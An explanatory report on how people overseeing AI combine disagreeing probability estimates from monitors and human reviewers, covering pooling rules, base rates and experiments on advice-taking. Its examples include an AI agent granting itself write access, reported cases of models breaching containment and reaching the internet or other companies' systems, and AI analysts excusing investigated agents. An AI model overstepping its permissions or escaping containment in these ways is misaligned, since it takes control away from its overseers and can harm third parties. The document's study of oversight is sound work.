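# How human overseers combine conflicting AI and human risk estimates

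## What does an overseer do when risk estimates disagree?

An overseer is a person who supervises an AI system, a screening programme or a caseload, receives risk estimates and must decide whether to act. A risk estimate is a stated probability that a particular harmful event has happened or will happen. Overseers often receive more than one estimate for the same event. Some come from people, and others come from monitors, which are automated systems that examine what an AI system does and report how likely it is that something is wrong. Psychologists have studied for decades how people use advice that conflicts with their own view, but most participants were lay people, and much less evidence comes from people who oversee AI.

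In an invented case, an AI agent at a software company is tidying a data store overnight. Partway through, it changes an access setting so that its account can write to a folder it could previously only read. A monitor processes the log and reports a 5% chance that the change was unauthorised. A human reviewer reads the same log and estimates 60%. The ticket for the task mentions the folder, but the reviewer can find nobody who granted write access. The overseer, an on-call engineer, has both estimates on a dashboard and must decide whether to pause the agent, which is still running.

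### Belief and action

The engineer has to estimate how likely it is, given both figures and any other evidence, that the agent acted without permission, and then decide what to do. These are separate tasks, since it can be reasonable to pause an agent that probably did nothing unauthorized.

Suppose a pause costs $500 in lost work whether or not the agent did anything wrong. Suppose also that an unauthorised change costs $5,000 on average, all of which a pause would prevent. Pausing is then cheaper on average whenever the probability of an unauthorised change exceeds 500/5,000, or 10%. This is the action threshold, the probability above which acting costs less, on average, than not acting. The monitor's 5% is below it and the reviewer's 60% is above it, so the engineer has to decide how far to believe each of them. If the damage would be $50,000, the threshold drops to 1%. Both estimates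 are then above it, and the engineer should pause the agent at once and sort out the disagreement afterwards. It therefore helps to work out the threshold before arguing about the probability.

The overseer should start from the base rate, which is how often the harmful event occurs among all cases of this kind. If 20 of the last 1,000 access changes by agents turned out to be unauthorised, the base rate is 2%. The monitor's estimate of 5% is low in absolute terms but two and a half times the base rate. The monitor and the reviewer both rate this change as more suspicious than an ordinary one, but they disagree about how much more.

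The engineer also needs to know how well calibrated each assessor is, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If an assessor is well calibrated, one in five of the cases they rate at 20% turns out to be harmful. If 15 of 100 earlier changes that the monitor put at 5% were unauthorised, the engineer should treat its current 5% as roughly 15%, which is above the 10% threshold for a pause. The reviewer's record matters just as much but will usually be harder to get, because one person may have said "60%" only a handful of times. Good calibration is not enough, though. With a base rate of 2%, a monitor that reported 2% for every access change would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the engineer tell which changes were unauthorised.

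Base rates matter a great deal for real monitors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation it has just had. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful. If, for illustration, the stronger classifier is always right and one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful and self-assessment catches 78 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 999. A flagged conversation therefore has a 78 in 1,077 chance of being harmful, or about 7%.

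The same figures show that monitors disagree in practice. Self-assessment does not flag 22% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flags, though it passes over only 6% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, self-assessment has also exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so an overseer who always sided with the stronger classifier would have missed it.

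The invented case is simpler than real ones because self-assessment doesn't produce a probability. It gives a priority score for human review, a type of harm and a one-sentence explanation. To compare a priority score with a colleague's 60%, someone first has to find out how often conversations with that score turn out to be harmful.

### Overseers at AI developers

The engineer in the case most resembles staff who review flagged activity at AI companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes in general terms how monitors and people work together at the company. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI relies mainly on containment (restricting what a model can reach) and monitoring to prevent harm during research, and does not yet rely on the model's own good behaviour. Monitors cover everything its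 frontier models generate at this stage. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job and alerts security staff.

On 20 September 2026, an agent working on a training task that involved search found a gap in its containment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The company stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

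Most of the delay came after a person had started looking. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, built since then, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system does not shorten the time people need to decide. The automatic stop removes the need for that decision for one kind of event, since OpenAI has in effect decided in advance that a model on the internet is always above the threshold. Access changes are harder to treat this way, because agents also have legitimate reasons to make them. For such cases a company needs rules for when a reviewer should escalate a concern, which are action thresholds stated in words. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists "clearer rules for when to escalate concerns" among the safeguards that OpenAI had strengthened.

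By March 2026 OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, over tens of millions of trajectories (a trajectory is the record of an agent's steps on one task). IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and that no real conversation reached the highest level. Two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation, reviewed the alerts. If "tens of millions" means at least twenty million, there was at most about one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories.

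This is a rate of alerts, not the base rate of misbehaviour, and it leaves out whatever the monitor missed. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison cannot include incidents that neither the employees nor the monitor noticed.

Outside investigators can also be overseers. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped their containment during a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated. It had six days on site, and the transcripts were as long as roughly 10,000 novels, so it used AI agents to analyse them. Semafor reports that these analysts sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents under investigation and described those agents' conduct too charitably. One did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen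 credentials as malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

METR's staff thus had two machine assessments that disagreed but were both too lenient, so any compromise between them would also have been too lenient. This looks like a case of shared errors, which are mistakes that several assessors make on the same cases because they use the same data, model or assumptions.

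### Clinicians, caseworkers and the law

Most people who oversee automated systems do so as part of another job. They are radiologists who read a mammogram next to a category suggested by an AI system, advisers at a job centre, or police officers with a risk score on the screen. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, collects such cases. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role.

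Polish job centres fell short on several of these. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser could therefore make a better estimate than the algorithm and still be unable to act on it.

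In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool. The EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, but frequent agreement doesn't seem enough to establish that. Overreliance means following advice when it is wrong, and officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how the cases turned out. Outcomes are also needed to identify underreliance, which means rejecting advice when it is right, because a count of overrides doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

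Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard an output or stop the system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

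### Measuring how far advice moves people

Workplace records usually contain the overseer's decision and leave out what the overseer thought before seeing the machine's figure. Without that, nobody can say how far the figure moved anyone. Psychologists get around the problem by asking twice. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant gives an estimate, sees advice, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the participant moves:

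$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose the engineer reads the agent's log before seeing anyone else's estimate and puts the risk at 20%. The engineer then sees the reviewer's estimate of 60% and settles on 30%. The engineer has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the reviewer's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the engineer ignored the reviewer, and a weight of 1 means the engineer adopted the reviewer's estimate. The weight measures only influence, so whether 0.25 was too little depends on how accurate the two of them are.

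Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran the procedure with 30 undergraduates and 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students first answered every question alone. They then saw each question again, with their own answer and that of one other student drawn at random from an earlier group, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5.

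The participants gave the advice too little weight, even though it was, if anything, slightly more accurate than their own first answers. The advisers were off by 49.6 years on average, and the participants' first answers by about 56. With hindsight, the best weight for the advice would have averaged 0.44. Yaniv attributes the gap to people being able to inspect the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. The students who knew more, and so presumably could think of more reasons for their answers, gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 among those who knew less.

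Even giving the advice this little weight reduced the average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv calculated that if everyone had given it an extra 0.17 of weight, the further gain would have been only 3 to 6%, too small to distinguish from chance, so most of the improvement came from considering a second opinion at all. Underweighting advice can matter more for an overseer, who has to act when the risk reaches a threshold. If the engineer should pause the agent at 35%, moving from 20% to 30% leaves it running, while weighting the two original estimates equally would have given 40% and stopped it.

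The size of the gap between 5% and 60% also matters. In a second study, with 48 participants, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from participants' first answers. The more knowledgeable half gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice only 0.17. The other half did not discount far advice more (0.44 for near and 0.49 for far). If experienced overseers behave like the first group, they will give the least weight to the estimates furthest from their own. That is sometimes sensible, since a very different figure may be a mistake, but it could also lead them to dismiss the only assessor who had noticed a problem.

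It is uncertain how much of this carries over to people who oversee AI. The participants were students guessing dates for small payments, their advisers were other students, and wrong answers had no bad consequences. People also favour their own view in other tasks. Yaniv cites an experiment by Harvey and Fischer in which people moved 20 to 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, and one by Lim and O'Connor in which they gave their own forecast about double the weight of a statistical one. So the tendency is probably fairly general, but the figure of 0.27 is not a reliable prediction for an engineer on call.

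That engineer may have no first estimate, only the two figures on the dashboard. The formula can then start from the monitor's figure instead. A final answer of 30% is 25 points above the monitor's 5%, and the reviewer's 60% is 55 points above it, so the reviewer gets a weight of about 0.45 and the monitor about 0.55. Whether those weights are good is a question about pooling, which means combining several probabilities into one by a stated rule. An answer of 70% would lie outside the range between the two figures, so no weighted average of them could produce it. Fewer than 5% of the answers in Yaniv's first study fell outside the range between first estimate and advice, but those students had only one adviser each and had already committed to an answer.

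## How should disagreeing estimates be combined?

How best to combine estimates of 5% and 60% depends on why the monitor and the reviewer disagree. If both read the same log and at least one of them misjudged it, the best estimate is probably between the two. If each noticed something the other missed, it can be well above both. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares the main rules for combining probabilities and concludes that none of them suits every case. Without some standard, though, nobody can say whether overseers who average two estimates, pick one or go beyond both are making a mistake.

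### Three rules

The plain average of two estimates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$p = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}$$

so 5% and 60% give 32.5%.

The other rules use odds, meaning the probability that something happened over the probability that it did not. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053, and 60% is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. To average the log-odds, the overseer takes the logarithm of each of these, averages the two logarithms and converts the result back into a probability. This is the same as taking the square root of the product of the odds $o_1$ and $o_2$:

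$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{o_1 \, o_2}$$

The product of the two odds is 0.079 and its square root is 0.281, which corresponds to a probability of 0.281/1.281, or about 22%. This is lower than the plain average because log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. A fall from 5% to 0.5% changes the log-odds about as much as a fall from 50% to 9%.

Bayesian combination adds up the evidence behind the estimates instead of averaging it. The overseer multiplies the two odds and divides by $o_0$, the odds of the base rate:

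$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{o_1 \, o_2}{o_0}$$

The formula divides by $o_0$ because each assessor has already taken the base rate into account, so multiplying their odds counts it twice. The combined estimate is about 7% if the base rate is 50% (where $o_0$ is 1), 24% if it is 20%, and 89% if it is 1%. The engineer's base rate of 2% gives 79%.

### Why a report of 5% can be alarming

If only 1% of access changes are unauthorised, the monitor's 5% and the reviewer's 60% can combine into 89% because both assessors have found grounds for suspicion. The odds before anyone looks are 1 to 99. The monitor's estimate raises them to 1 to 19, so its finding must be about five times as common among unauthorised changes as among authorised ones. The reviewer's estimate implies a finding about 150 times as common. If the findings really are separate, the engineer should count both.

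If the base rate is 20%, the same report of 5% is reassuring. The monitor's evidence lowers the odds from 1:4 to 1:19 and points in the opposite direction from the reviewer's.

All this assumes that both assessors started from the base rate, but a human reviewer may not have. Suppose the reviewer read the log and put the chance that the agent had overstepped at 60%, without considering how rare unauthorised changes are. The reviewer has in effect started from even odds, so the evidence multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Applying that to the monitor's 5% gives 7% instead of 79%. Dietrich and List provide a general formula for assessors with different starting points, but the overseer has to know those starting points to use it. It would help to ask the reviewer what figure they would have given before opening the log.

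### Matching the rule to the disagreement

If the monitor and the reviewer have only the same log, and each reads it with some random error, there is no separate evidence to add up, and averaging their estimates cancels part of the error. Dietrich and List favour the log-odds average here because it gives the same answer whether new information arrives before or after the pooling. Suppose a new log entry is three times as likely if the change was unauthorised as if it was authorised. The log-odds average then gives 46% in either order. The plain average gives 48% if the engineer updates both estimates first, but 59% if the engineer averages them first.

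A single very low estimate can dominate the log-odds average, which is a weakness when automated monitors can report very small numbers. If the monitor had reported 0.01% instead of 5%, the plain average would still be 30%, but the log-odds average would drop to 1.2%. That drop is sensible if the monitor has found written permission for the change, but if the monitor is merely overconfident, its error has effectively overridden the reviewer's estimate.

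*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average using an example in which two experts say 1% and 10% and a listener has no idea which to trust. If one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The log-odds average gives 3.2%. By the same reasoning, 32.5% is exactly right for the engineer if one of the two assessors opened the wrong log and nobody knows which.

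*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) seems to contradict this. It proves that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best way to combine them, because no set of information would justify the average, even when each forecast is justified. But the proof assumes that every forecaster knows something, whereas the argument for the plain average applies when one estimate may be worthless.

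An overseer may need to know whether two estimates rest on the same evidence before combining them. Neyman (2024) gives an example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. Two people forecast whether a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin's bias is unknown, and every possible bias is equally likely. Each person has seen one flip land heads, and each correctly says 2/3. The combined forecast should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips. Both people report 2/3 in either case, so the overseer cannot tell from the reports alone which combined forecast is correct.

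The Bayesian formula gives 4/5 for the two different flips, which is too high because both flips, though separate, are evidence about the same unknown bias. The formula is exact only if the monitor's reading does not help predict the reviewer's once it is known whether the change was authorised. Two assessors with the same log will rarely meet this condition. They would come closer if the monitor saw only the log and the reviewer only searched for a record of approval.

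Most real cases fall somewhere in between, and a single formula covers the range:

$$\ln o = \ln o_0 + w(\ln o_1 - \ln o_0) + w(\ln o_2 - \ln o_0)$$

$w$ is the share of each assessor's evidence that the overseer counts. Setting $w$ to 1/2 gives the log-odds average, and 1 gives the Bayesian answer. With a base rate of 2%, a $w$ of 3/4 combines estimates of 5% and 60% into 51%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, derive a weight of $1/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ for $k$ equally good assessors whose information has correlation $\rho$. For two assessors with a correlation of 0.5, the weight is 2/3, which gives about 40% in the same example. They worked on a slightly different scale from log-odds, so this is only a rough guide.

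Shared errors make it dangerous to count agreeing reports as independent evidence. If nine monitors all report 5% and the base rate is 2%, Bayes' rule gives a combined estimate of 99% when their evidence is independent, but 12% when the nine are equivalent to only two independent monitors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, cite an audit in which nine AI judges supplied only about two independent votes. No weighting can correct a mistake that every assessor makes, such as when METR's two AI analysts were both too lenient.

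### When one assessor is more accurate

Assessors also differ in accuracy. The overseer should first correct each figure for the assessor's track record, as with the monitor whose reports of 5% turned out to mean 15%. The overseer should then give the more accurate assessor more weight, and good weights have to be based on past cases.

Forecasting research offers some evidence about how much combining estimates helps. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tests an AI system on questions from busy prediction markets, where the price pools many people's bets. The market scored 0.111 and the AI system 0.126. The best-fitting weighted average gave the AI system about a third of the weight and scored 0.106,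 so including the less accurate forecasts still improved on the market alone. On another set of questions, the AI system was clearly better than the market (0.075 against 0.097), and mixing in the market price made its forecasts slightly worse.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to combine estimates from 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters. The plain average was at least as accurate as both forecasters in 66% of pairs, and the log-odds average in 61%. With weights learned from past questions, the figure rose to 96%, so the weights mattered much more than the choice between the two averages.

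The evidence is mixed on which average is better. Neyman reports that log-odds averaging typically does better on real data. Reeves and Pennock, in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, found that it did worse in a contest to forecast American football games, except when they could pick out the best forecasters in advance.

Learned weights may be harder to use for overseeing AI agents. Peng and colleagues had about 500 or more resolved questions to learn from for each pair. If 2% of access changes are unauthorised, 500 checked changes contain only about ten unauthorised ones, which is very little data for fitting weights. Forecasting questions also resolve publicly, while an unauthorised change that nobody notices is recorded as harmless. Until a company has more outcomes to learn from, equal weights are probably the safer default.

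### Pushing the answer away from 50%

Forecasting teams often push a pooled estimate further from 50%, which they call extremizing. As in the coin example, people who saw different evidence pointing the same way should be more confident together than any of them is alone, and averaging their estimates doesn't reflect this. Another reason to extremize is that AI forecasters tend to hedge towards 50%.

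A common method is to multiply the log-odds of the pooled estimate by √3 (about 1.73), which moves the estimate away from 50%. In *AIA Forecaster*, this improved the Brier score of an average of ten AI forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, with the largest gains on forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. A forecast on the wrong side of 50% gets worse, because it moves further from the truth. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that the same multiplier worsened the score of another set of pooled AI forecasts from 0.1517 to 0.1542. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, within its model, that a small adjustment is more likely to help than to harm, but leaves open how large an adjustment is safe.

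A more basic problem for overseers is that 50% is usually the wrong point to push away from. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue for pushing estimates away from the base rate instead. They give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast there is bolder than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%.

The difference is large in the engineer's case, where the log-odds average was 22%. Multiplying its log-odds by √3 moves it away from 50%, down to 10%. Multiplying its distance from the 2% base rate, in log-odds, by the same factor raises it to 66%. An engineer who used the standard correction from forecasting would therefore move the estimate in the wrong direction, unless the assessors' evidence overlapped so much that the average needed no correction.

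When estimates rely on overlapping information, their average may even need to move toward the base rate rather than away from it. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two lenders each know how two past borrowers behaved, and one of those borrowers is the same person. One lender saw two defaults and puts the next borrower's risk at 75%. The other saw one default and puts it at 50%. The average is 62.5%, but the lenders have seen only three borrowers between them, two of whom defaulted, and the correct answer is 60%, which is closer to the base rate of 50%.

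They also tested their method on about a million home loans, of which 8.5% defaulted, and about 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. Three statistical models estimated the probability of a default or defect in each case. On the loans, the plain average did worse than the best single model. On the cars, it did worse on one measure of accuracy and better on two others. The fitted combination did slightly better than the plain average and the best single model on every measure, for loans and cars alike. In about 80% of cases, it was further from the base rate than the plain average was. Predicting these rare bad outcomes is more like an overseer's problem than most forecasting questions are, but the test included no human estimates.

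### When the choice of rule changes the decision

Suppose a missed incident does 20 times as much harm as a pause. The action threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. Every answer so far, from 7% to 89%, is above this threshold, so the engineer can pause the agent without deciding which rule is right.

The rule starts to matter when a missed incident costs less. At the engineer's original costs of $500 for a pause and $5,000 for a missed incident, the threshold is 10%. It rises to 25% if a missed incident costs only four times as much as a pause.

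| Rule | Combined estimate | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 32.5% | pause | pause | pause |
| Log-odds average | 22% | pause | pause | let it run |
| Bayesian, base rate 50% | 7% | pause | let it run | let it run |
| Bayesian, base rate 20% | 24% | pause | pause | let it run |
| Bayesian, base rate 2% | 79% | pause | pause | pause |
| Bayesian, base rate 1% | 89% | pause | pause | pause |

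Some of these differences have only small consequences. At the 25% threshold, the plain average and the log-odds average lead to different decisions. If the true probability is 22%, the expected loss is 0.88 if the agent runs and 1 if it is paused, so an unnecessary pause adds only 0.12.

If the two assessors used separate evidence and the base rate is 2%, the true probability is 79%. An engineer who relied on the log-odds average would then let the agent run, with an average loss of about 3.2, compared with a loss of 1 from pausing it. Finding out the base rate and whether the assessors used separate evidence is therefore more useful than arguing over which average to use.

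### How often good assessors disagree

An overseer may take a split between assessors as a sign that one of them is broken. But good assessors split often. Suppose each of $K$ assessors gives a yes-or-no verdict, is right with probability $p$, and makes mistakes independently of the rest. They agree only if all are right or all are wrong, so the chance of a split is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

Three independent assessors who are each right 90% of the time disagree in 27% of cases, and five disagree in 41%. But the majority is right in 97% of all cases with three assessors and 99% with five.

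Sasahara and colleagues calculate what happens in larger panels, using a stricter definition under which a panel counts as split only if at least two advisers are on each side. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a split in about 61% of cases. If each adviser is less than 80% accurate, splits eventually become more common than correct majorities as the panel grows. At 70% accuracy, this happens with 14 advisers. The paper does not test how people react to the splits.

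The size of the split still affects how likely the majority is to be right. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. It is therefore reasonable to trust a narrow majority less.

When harm is rare, a majority vote can also mislead. Suppose 2% of changes are unauthorised, and three independent assessors each correctly classify 90% of unauthorised changes and 90% of authorised ones. If two of them call a change unauthorised and the third disagrees, the chance that the two are right is only about 16%. If all three agree that it is unauthorised, the chance is 94%. At a threshold of 10%, the engineer should pause the agent in both cases, even though after a two-to-one vote the change was most likely authorised.

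Too little disagreement can also be a warning sign. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers, each 70% accurate. Independent advisers would split on about 95% of cases, but when the factors behind their answers had a correlation of 0.5, the panel split on only 63%. All 14 of these correlated advisers were wrong together in about one in 66 cases, compared with one in 20 million for independent advisers. A company could compare how often its monitors split with what the formula predicts, and treat fewer splits than predicted as possible evidence of shared errors. It would have to compare cases of similar difficulty, since monitors also agree more often on easy cases.

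## Do people average the estimates, choose one, or go beyond both?

People who receive two conflicting probabilities usually settle near the average. Some choose one of the two instead, and only a minority give an answer above both. But an engineer should go above both if the base rate is 2% and two assessors used separate evidence to reach estimates of 5% and 60%, because these combine to 79%.

### When people average

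Budescu and Yu (2006), in *To Bayes or Not to Bayes?*, compared two accounts of how people combine forecasts. People might average the forecasts, or they might multiply the odds as in the Bayesian formula, treating the advisers' evidence as separate whether or not it is. Participants made many decisions using probabilities from two or three advisers. Each adviser saw several diagnostic cues, and the advisers' cues overlapped to varying degrees.

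Overall, participants' answers were closest to a simple average of the advisers' forecasts. The average predicted their answers well when the advisers disagreed, and participants were less confident in those cases. But when the advisers gave extreme forecasts that closely agreed, participants were confident and their answers looked more Bayesian.

On this evidence, the engineer will probably treat 5% and 60% as a disagreement and average them to about 32.5%. But both estimates are above the 2% base rate, so averaging them discards some of the evidence.

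### Five simple rules

In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2026) asked students in New York and East Anglia about a newborn who tests positive for a rare genetic trait on two separate tests. Of the babies who test positive, 70% have the trait on test A and 20% on test B. If 1% of all newborns have the trait, the probability that this one has it is 98.3%. This is higher than 70% because a positive result on test B is also evidence for the trait, making it 20 times as likely as it was before the test.

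The survey said only that the trait affects "a very small proportion" of newborns. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore counted any answer of at least 91% as correct, because the true answer falls in that range if the proportion is 5% or less. Only 3% of the 93 students who received this question gave such an answer. Many of the others used one of a few simple rules.

| Rule | Calculation for 70% and 20% | Answer | Share of students | Same rule for 5% and 60% |
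|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.7 × 0.2 | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| Minimum | the lower figure | 20% | not separately reported | 5% |
| Average | (70 + 20) / 2 | 45% | 20% | 32.5% |
| Maximum | the higher figure | 70% | 14% | 60% |
| Complement | 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 | 76% | 4% | 62% |
| Bayesian, base rate 1% | odds multiplied | 98.3% | 3% | 89% |

The product is the probability that two unrelated events both happen, not the probability of the trait given both test results. It is always below both figures, so a second positive test makes the trait look less likely. With the minimum, the answer can't be higher than the weaker test's figure, and the maximum ignores the weaker test. Averaging treats the two figures as rough guesses at the same quantity. The complement is the probability that at least one of two unrelated events happens. It is the only one of the five simple rules that gives an answer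 above both figures, but it ignores the base rate and so gives only 76%.

The choice of rule can determine whether the engineer pauses the agent. At a threshold of 10%, the engineer would leave it running under the product or the minimum and pause it under any of the other rules.

The pattern was similar when Piccione and Rubinstein changed the figures to 80% and 60%, or changed the story to one about students who go on to graduate school. In each of those versions, 27% of participants gave the exact average and 1% gave a correct answer. Across all three versions, about a fifth of participants gave an estimate above the higher figure.

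Most people also seem to stick to one rule. Another 92 students estimated the risk for two babies at once, one with test figures of 70% and 20% and the other with 50% and 40%. About 60% of them applied the same rule to both, and half of those used the average, which gives 45% for each baby. The second baby is slightly more likely to have the trait, but using the maximum makes the first look much more likely, and no student gave correct answers.

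In another version, 20% of newborns had the trait. Test B's 20% then matches the base rate, so a positive result on it adds no information and the correct answer is 70%. Nobody should have answered above both figures, but 16% of participants still did, compared with 20% in the original version. Another 17% answered 70%, though some may just have picked the higher number.

These students earned nothing extra for accuracy and typically spent about two minutes on the question, so a careful overseer might do better. But training in related subjects may not help much. In an earlier version of the paper, Piccione and Rubinstein (2024) report a pilot survey where nearly all participants were current or former game theory students, and the results did not differ significantly. The right answer also surprised many of their colleagues who knew probability theory.

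Averaging was less dominant here than in Budescu and Yu's experiments. It was the most common of the simple rules when the trait was rare, but only 30% of the students who estimated the risk for two babies used it for both. The task may explain the difference, since people could be more inclined to multiply when asked about medical tests than when given forecasts from advisers. Averaging is a reasonable description of how a group behaves, but it is a poor way to predict what one engineer will do.

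### What averaging costs

Averaging does the most harm when an action requires near-certainty. Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate this with a model in which two jurors must both vote guilty to convict. One defendant in ten is guilty, and each juror sees a separate piece of evidence that is misleading 10% of the time. Each juror wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 89%. One incriminating piece of evidence raises that probability from 10% to 50%, and two raise it to 90%.

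A juror's vote matters only if the other juror votes guilty, so each can treat the other's guilty vote as a second piece of evidence. Jurors who combine the two correctly convict 81% of guilty defendants and 1% of innocent ones. Jurors who average 50% and 50% stay at 50% and never convict. A company that requires two reviewers to agree before it takes a drastic step, such as cutting off a large customer, could have the same problem. This problem matters less for pausing an agent, because 50% is already far above a 10% threshold.

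In a second model in the paper, each newcomer to a population gets a private signal about which of two equally likely possibilities is true, and averages it with the opinion of one existing member. If the signals are wrong a third of the time, a third of the population permanently leans the wrong way, the same share as if nobody had consulted anyone. This happens because the existing opinion is never strong enough to outweigh the new signal, which therefore always decides which side of 50% the average falls on. Engineers who hand an unresolved case from one to the next could likewise lean the wrong way as often as if they had worked alone, if each averages a fresh reading with the previous engineer's figure.

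### Words push people further than numbers

*Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies with 7,334 participants. When advisers gave numbers, participants typically moved towards the average. But when two advisers both called an event "likely", participants tended to conclude that it was "very likely", which Mislavsky and Gaertig call "counting" the forecasts.

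Teigen and colleagues (2022) recount an example about a stock price in *Combining verbal forecasts*. If two advisers both gave a 60–69% probability that the price would rise, most people thought 60–69% was the right forecast. But if both said "rather likely", many people thought a rise was "quite likely" or even "very likely". The effect also worked downwards. People stayed at 30–39% when both advisers said 30–39%, but moved towards "quite unlikely" when both said "rather unlikely".

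The reason for this is unclear. According to Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, participants probably did not think a second verbal forecast gave them more new information, and Mislavsky and Gaertig found no strong evidence for any of the other explanations they tested. Teigen and colleagues attribute the effect to the direction of the phrase. "Likely" draws attention to the event happening and "unlikely" to it not happening, and two phrases that point the same way reinforce each other.

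The downward effect is worrying for rare harms. Suppose two reviewers with separate evidence each write that an unauthorised change is "rather unlikely", and each means about 30%. If the base rate is 2%, the combined probability is 90%. An engineer who received the two numbers would probably stay at about 30%, which is far too low, and one who received the two phrases would probably go lower still. Giving numbers at least avoids that further drop.

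### Do people notice separate evidence?

Earlier research found that people mostly ignore how much their advisers' evidence overlaps. One suggested reason is that people focus on what they can see, such as the forecasts and whether they agree, and neglect the process that produced them. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl (2024) tested what happens when that process is obvious.

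Online participants estimated a doubles team's chance of winning a tennis match after hearing forecasts from two scouts. The team's players had been paired at random, so their skills were unrelated. In half the trials both scouts had watched both players, and in the other half each scout had watched a different player. Participants gave one estimate after the first scout's forecast and another after the second's.

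In the first study, with 241 participants, the two scouts always gave matching forecasts in the trials that counted, such as 70% and 70%. Someone who averages would not move after the second forecast, and participants didn't move on 57% of trials. On 35% they moved further from the middle of the scale. The mean outward move was 0.38 points on a nine-point scale when the scouts had watched different players and 0.22 when they had watched the same ones, so participants did notice the difference. But if the scale runs evenly from 0% to 100%, Bayes' rule gives a move of a little over one point for separate evidence, about three times as far as participants moved.

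Words again moved participants more than numbers did, by an average of 0.45 points compared with 0.15. Words did not make participants more sensitive to whether the evidence was separate.

A second study, with 238 participants, used forecasts one step apart, such as 70% and 80%. The effect of separate evidence was about the same size, but the order of the forecasts mattered far more. Someone who hears 70% and then 80% has to move up to reach the average, while someone who hears 80% first has to move down. When an overseer's two estimates are as far apart as 5% and 60%, the move towards a compromise will probably be much larger than any adjustment for separate evidence.

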